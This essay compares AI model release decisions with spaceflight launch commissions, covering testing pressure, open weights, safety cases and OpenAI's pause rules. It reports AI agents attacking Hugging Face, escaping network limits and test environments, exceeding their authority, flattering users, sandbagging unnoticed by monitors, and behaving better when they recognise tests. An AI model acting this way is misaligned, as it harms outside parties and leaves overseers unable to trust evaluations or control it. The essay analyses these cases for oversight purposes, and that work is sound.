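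When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. On that view, a model release is more like a software update than a rocket launch.

### A new launch every few weeks

A release date is a poor reason to cut an AI model's tests short, because the company can postpone the release without missing an orbit, and a finished model does not corrode like a fuelled missile. Companies can also postpone earlier stages of development. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models, the stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text, by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident.

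But rivals' release dates still matter, and they come much more often than in spaceflight. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 only about a month after GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi thought was too fast. Frequent releases do have some advantages. If each model differs only a little from the last, earlier tests are more relevant to it, and a company that skips one release can catch up with the next.

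When a company releases a model every month or two, its engineers always have little time to explain an anomaly before the next release is due. Starliner's managers had the same problem with the spacecraft's thrusters. AI companies therefore face schedule pressure too, even though their release dates are easier to move than launch dates.

### The builder as judge

Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where developers define, run and enforce most of the tests of their own models. Soviet State Commissions also included the designer, but alongside representatives of the customer and the state. NASA, as Boeing's customer, could refuse to put its astronauts on Starliner, whereas an AI company's customers have no such say in whether it releases a model.

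The best defence of this arrangement is that much of the knowledge needed to test an advanced model comes from building one, so an outside board might catch fewer faults than the company's own staff. This is a better reason to put company engineers on the board than to exclude everyone else.

The companies also control what outsiders can see and publish. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

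In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their contacts with an outside researcher. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three disputed this account and said they had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand. Whoever is right, an engineer who wants an outsider's opinion on a model's design now has good reason to hesitate. On Starliner, too, some of the people who were supposed to raise objections lacked the data to do so.

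### A much longer safety record

Companies that count trouble-free releases as proof of safety repeat the mistake managers made with the Shuttle's O-rings and foam. But a popular model can build up a much longer record than any rocket. If a model completes a million ordinary tasks without causing a particular harm, the calculation used for the Shuttle's 24 safe flights puts the upper limit on the rate of that harm at about three in a million. OpenAI says it took advantage of this volume before releasing Astra by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that it found about half as many serious warning signs as with Astra's predecessor.

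This kind of evidence is strong for common, visible harms in ordinary use, but weak for rare catastrophes, attackers who have not yet tried, and harms that nobody notices. It also becomes less useful when a more capable model arrives, since the new model may be able to do things the old one could not. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring new evidence for each generation.

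### Taking a model back

A launch commission cannot recall a rocket after ignition, but a company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did in about 24 hours with its flattering GPT-4o update. Such a company can also start with a few trusted customers, watch what happens and stop if necessary. It can therefore reasonably release a chatbot with more doubts than NASA could accept about a crewed capsule.

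A company can no longer withdraw a model once it publishes the weights, because it cannot delete other people's copies. Publishing the weights is therefore at least as final as launching a rocket, and it may be worse, since a dangerous model can be copied indefinitely while a rocket fails only once.

Agents are a harder case because switching off an agent that has broken into someone's systems does not return the stolen data. Robinson wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. That is true of any method that relies on learning from mistakes, and the failures are tolerable only while they are small and the company can repair the damage.

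Releasing a model in stages can also make people less careful. If the model moves to the next group of customers unless someone proves it is harmful, doubters face the same impossible task as Thiokol's engineers. Barkett and colleagues would require positive evidence of safety at each stage and would let people who are not responsible for shipping the product stop the release.

### Accidents before any release

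OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another agent escaped its network restrictions during training in September 2026. A committee that met only to approve public releases would have acted too late to prevent either incident. OpenAI's older rules partly shared this weakness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required models at the High level to have adequate safeguards before deployment, but only models at the Critical level also needed them during development.

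Rockets, like AI models, can be dangerous before they are launched. The R-16 missile killed dozens of people on its pad before anyone had given the order to launch, so the Soviet commissions had good reason to vote separately on fuelling. Training a model that can attack computer systems needs a similar decision, although it is harder to tell when the danger begins than when fuelling starts. Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, jumped within a few days.

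OpenAI has since introduced rules for stopping work at this stage. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Few rocket crews have been able to stop so quickly, but this helps only if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

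### Faults without a broken part

Engineers could take a returned Shuttle booster apart and measure how deeply its O-rings had burned. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are much harder to identify, and that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is an anomaly. A model's tendency to deceive is spread through billions of numbers, so inspectors cannot trace it to a single faulty one.

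But physical evidence did not always lead to the right answer. Investigators and designers disagreed for years about why Komarov's parachute had jammed, and NASA wrongly blamed Starliner's helium leak on a single seal. AI researchers also have an advantage over rocket engineers, because they can run the same model thousands of times under identical conditions, and can retrain it without one suspected part of its training to see whether the bad behaviour goes away. OpenAI traced much of GPT-4o's flattery to training on customers' ratings.

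Repairs are a bigger problem for the comparison. A technician can replace a valve's seal without changing the engine, but training a model out of one habit may give it another. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than its predecessor and was also more likely to exceed its authority. A commission reviewing a repaired rocket can often concentrate on the new part, whereas a developer who retrains a model has to repeat tests that the old version passed, including those that seem unrelated to the repair.

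### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a rocket valve, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.83, which means that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models are much more capable, so they may do better.

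Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, and more often when they were not. The problem remained when OpenAI released Astra, which often recognised Apollo's tests. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test when pushed to, without its monitors noticing.

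Suppose a model passes 300 alignment tests without misbehaving. If the tests are realistic, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below about 1 per cent. But if the model recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 60 results are evidence of how it behaves unobserved, and the upper limit rises to about 5 per cent. If it recognises every test, the company has learned nothing about its unobserved behaviour, and another thousand tests of the same kind would not help. In the decision rule for running one more test, recognition lowers the chance that the test will find the fault.

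Rocket tests can also mislead, as they did with the fuel lines on Apollo 6, but engineers can make them more realistic, for example by using a vacuum chamber. AI developers can make their tests more realistic too, but a more capable model, unlike a fuel line, may still detect that it is being tested.

Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of test runs. A developer should take a bad result like this seriously, whatever the model believed at the time. But a clean result needs other evidence to support it, such as monitoring of real work. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

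### People who never agreed to the risk

The comparison is weaker on consent, because the people put at risk by an AI system may not have agreed to it. Komarov knew that he was flying an untested spacecraft, although nobody knew that its parachute would fail. Hugging Face, however, had not volunteered for OpenAI's test. Robinson worries about power and water supplies, where a model could harm people who may never have used it.

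Spaceflight has endangered bystanders too, and the Marines on the V-22 had little choice about flying in it. Delaying an AI release can also harm outsiders, since the model might have found security flaws before criminals did. These examples make the difference between launches and releases smaller, but an astronaut can still ask about the heat shield and refuse to fly, while an AI developer can't ask everyone who uses electricity whether they accept the risk.

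NASA requires people exposed to a risk to consent to it, but AI has no direct equivalent of this rule. The nearest substitute is a decision by a public authority, which can weigh losses that an AI company would not bear. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The company still decides on society's behalf whether to release individual systems.

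### What goes into a safety case?

Some people who take the comparison seriously want AI developers to adopt the safety case, which other dangerous industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's argument to deployment in a given context, so the case has to state a specific claim and the conditions under which it holds, present the evidence, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, "The model will not help a beginner make a known pathogen while it runs on our servers with these filters" is specific enough for a reviewer to challenge, while "The model is safe" is too vague.

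*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The explanation depends on how the model is released, because a case that relies on the developer's filters no longer holds once anyone can download the model and remove them.

Apollo is testing four claims at OpenAI that illustrate how such an argument works: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Together these would make a fairly convincing case, but more than one can fail for the same reason, as two valves with the same bad seal can. If the monitors miss such reasoning, some attempts during internal use may have gone unnoticed, so the absence of known attempts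 becomes much weaker evidence, and Astra's reasoning had already become harder to monitor.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that would require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be good enough to count as safety cases. They would explain how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and a run would pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal use or public release.

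*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI intends to review training runs. A colleague from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to stop all the affected runs.

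The main objection is that nobody yet has the evidence to complete such a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. When OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases, it also wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. An argument that a model will behave well when nobody is watching depends on tests that models can recognise as tests. A narrower argument, that a model cannot reach the internet from a particular computer, is easier to support.

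A polished safety case may do harm if it makes weak evidence look complete. The Shuttle's fuel tank project also had a written argument that flying with the foam unchanged added no risk. Barkett and colleagues warn that organisations can follow every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

Still, a written case lets a critic see which claim lacks evidence. If the developers cannot supply that evidence, they can restrict the model to uses that do not depend on the claim, or stop. OpenAI's dissent report is perhaps the most useful part of the proposal, because it makes objecting someone's job. At Thiokol in 1986, engineers had to volunteer their objections, and their managers then decided without them. But OpenAI describes vetoes only for its own executives, not for the person who writes the dissent report.
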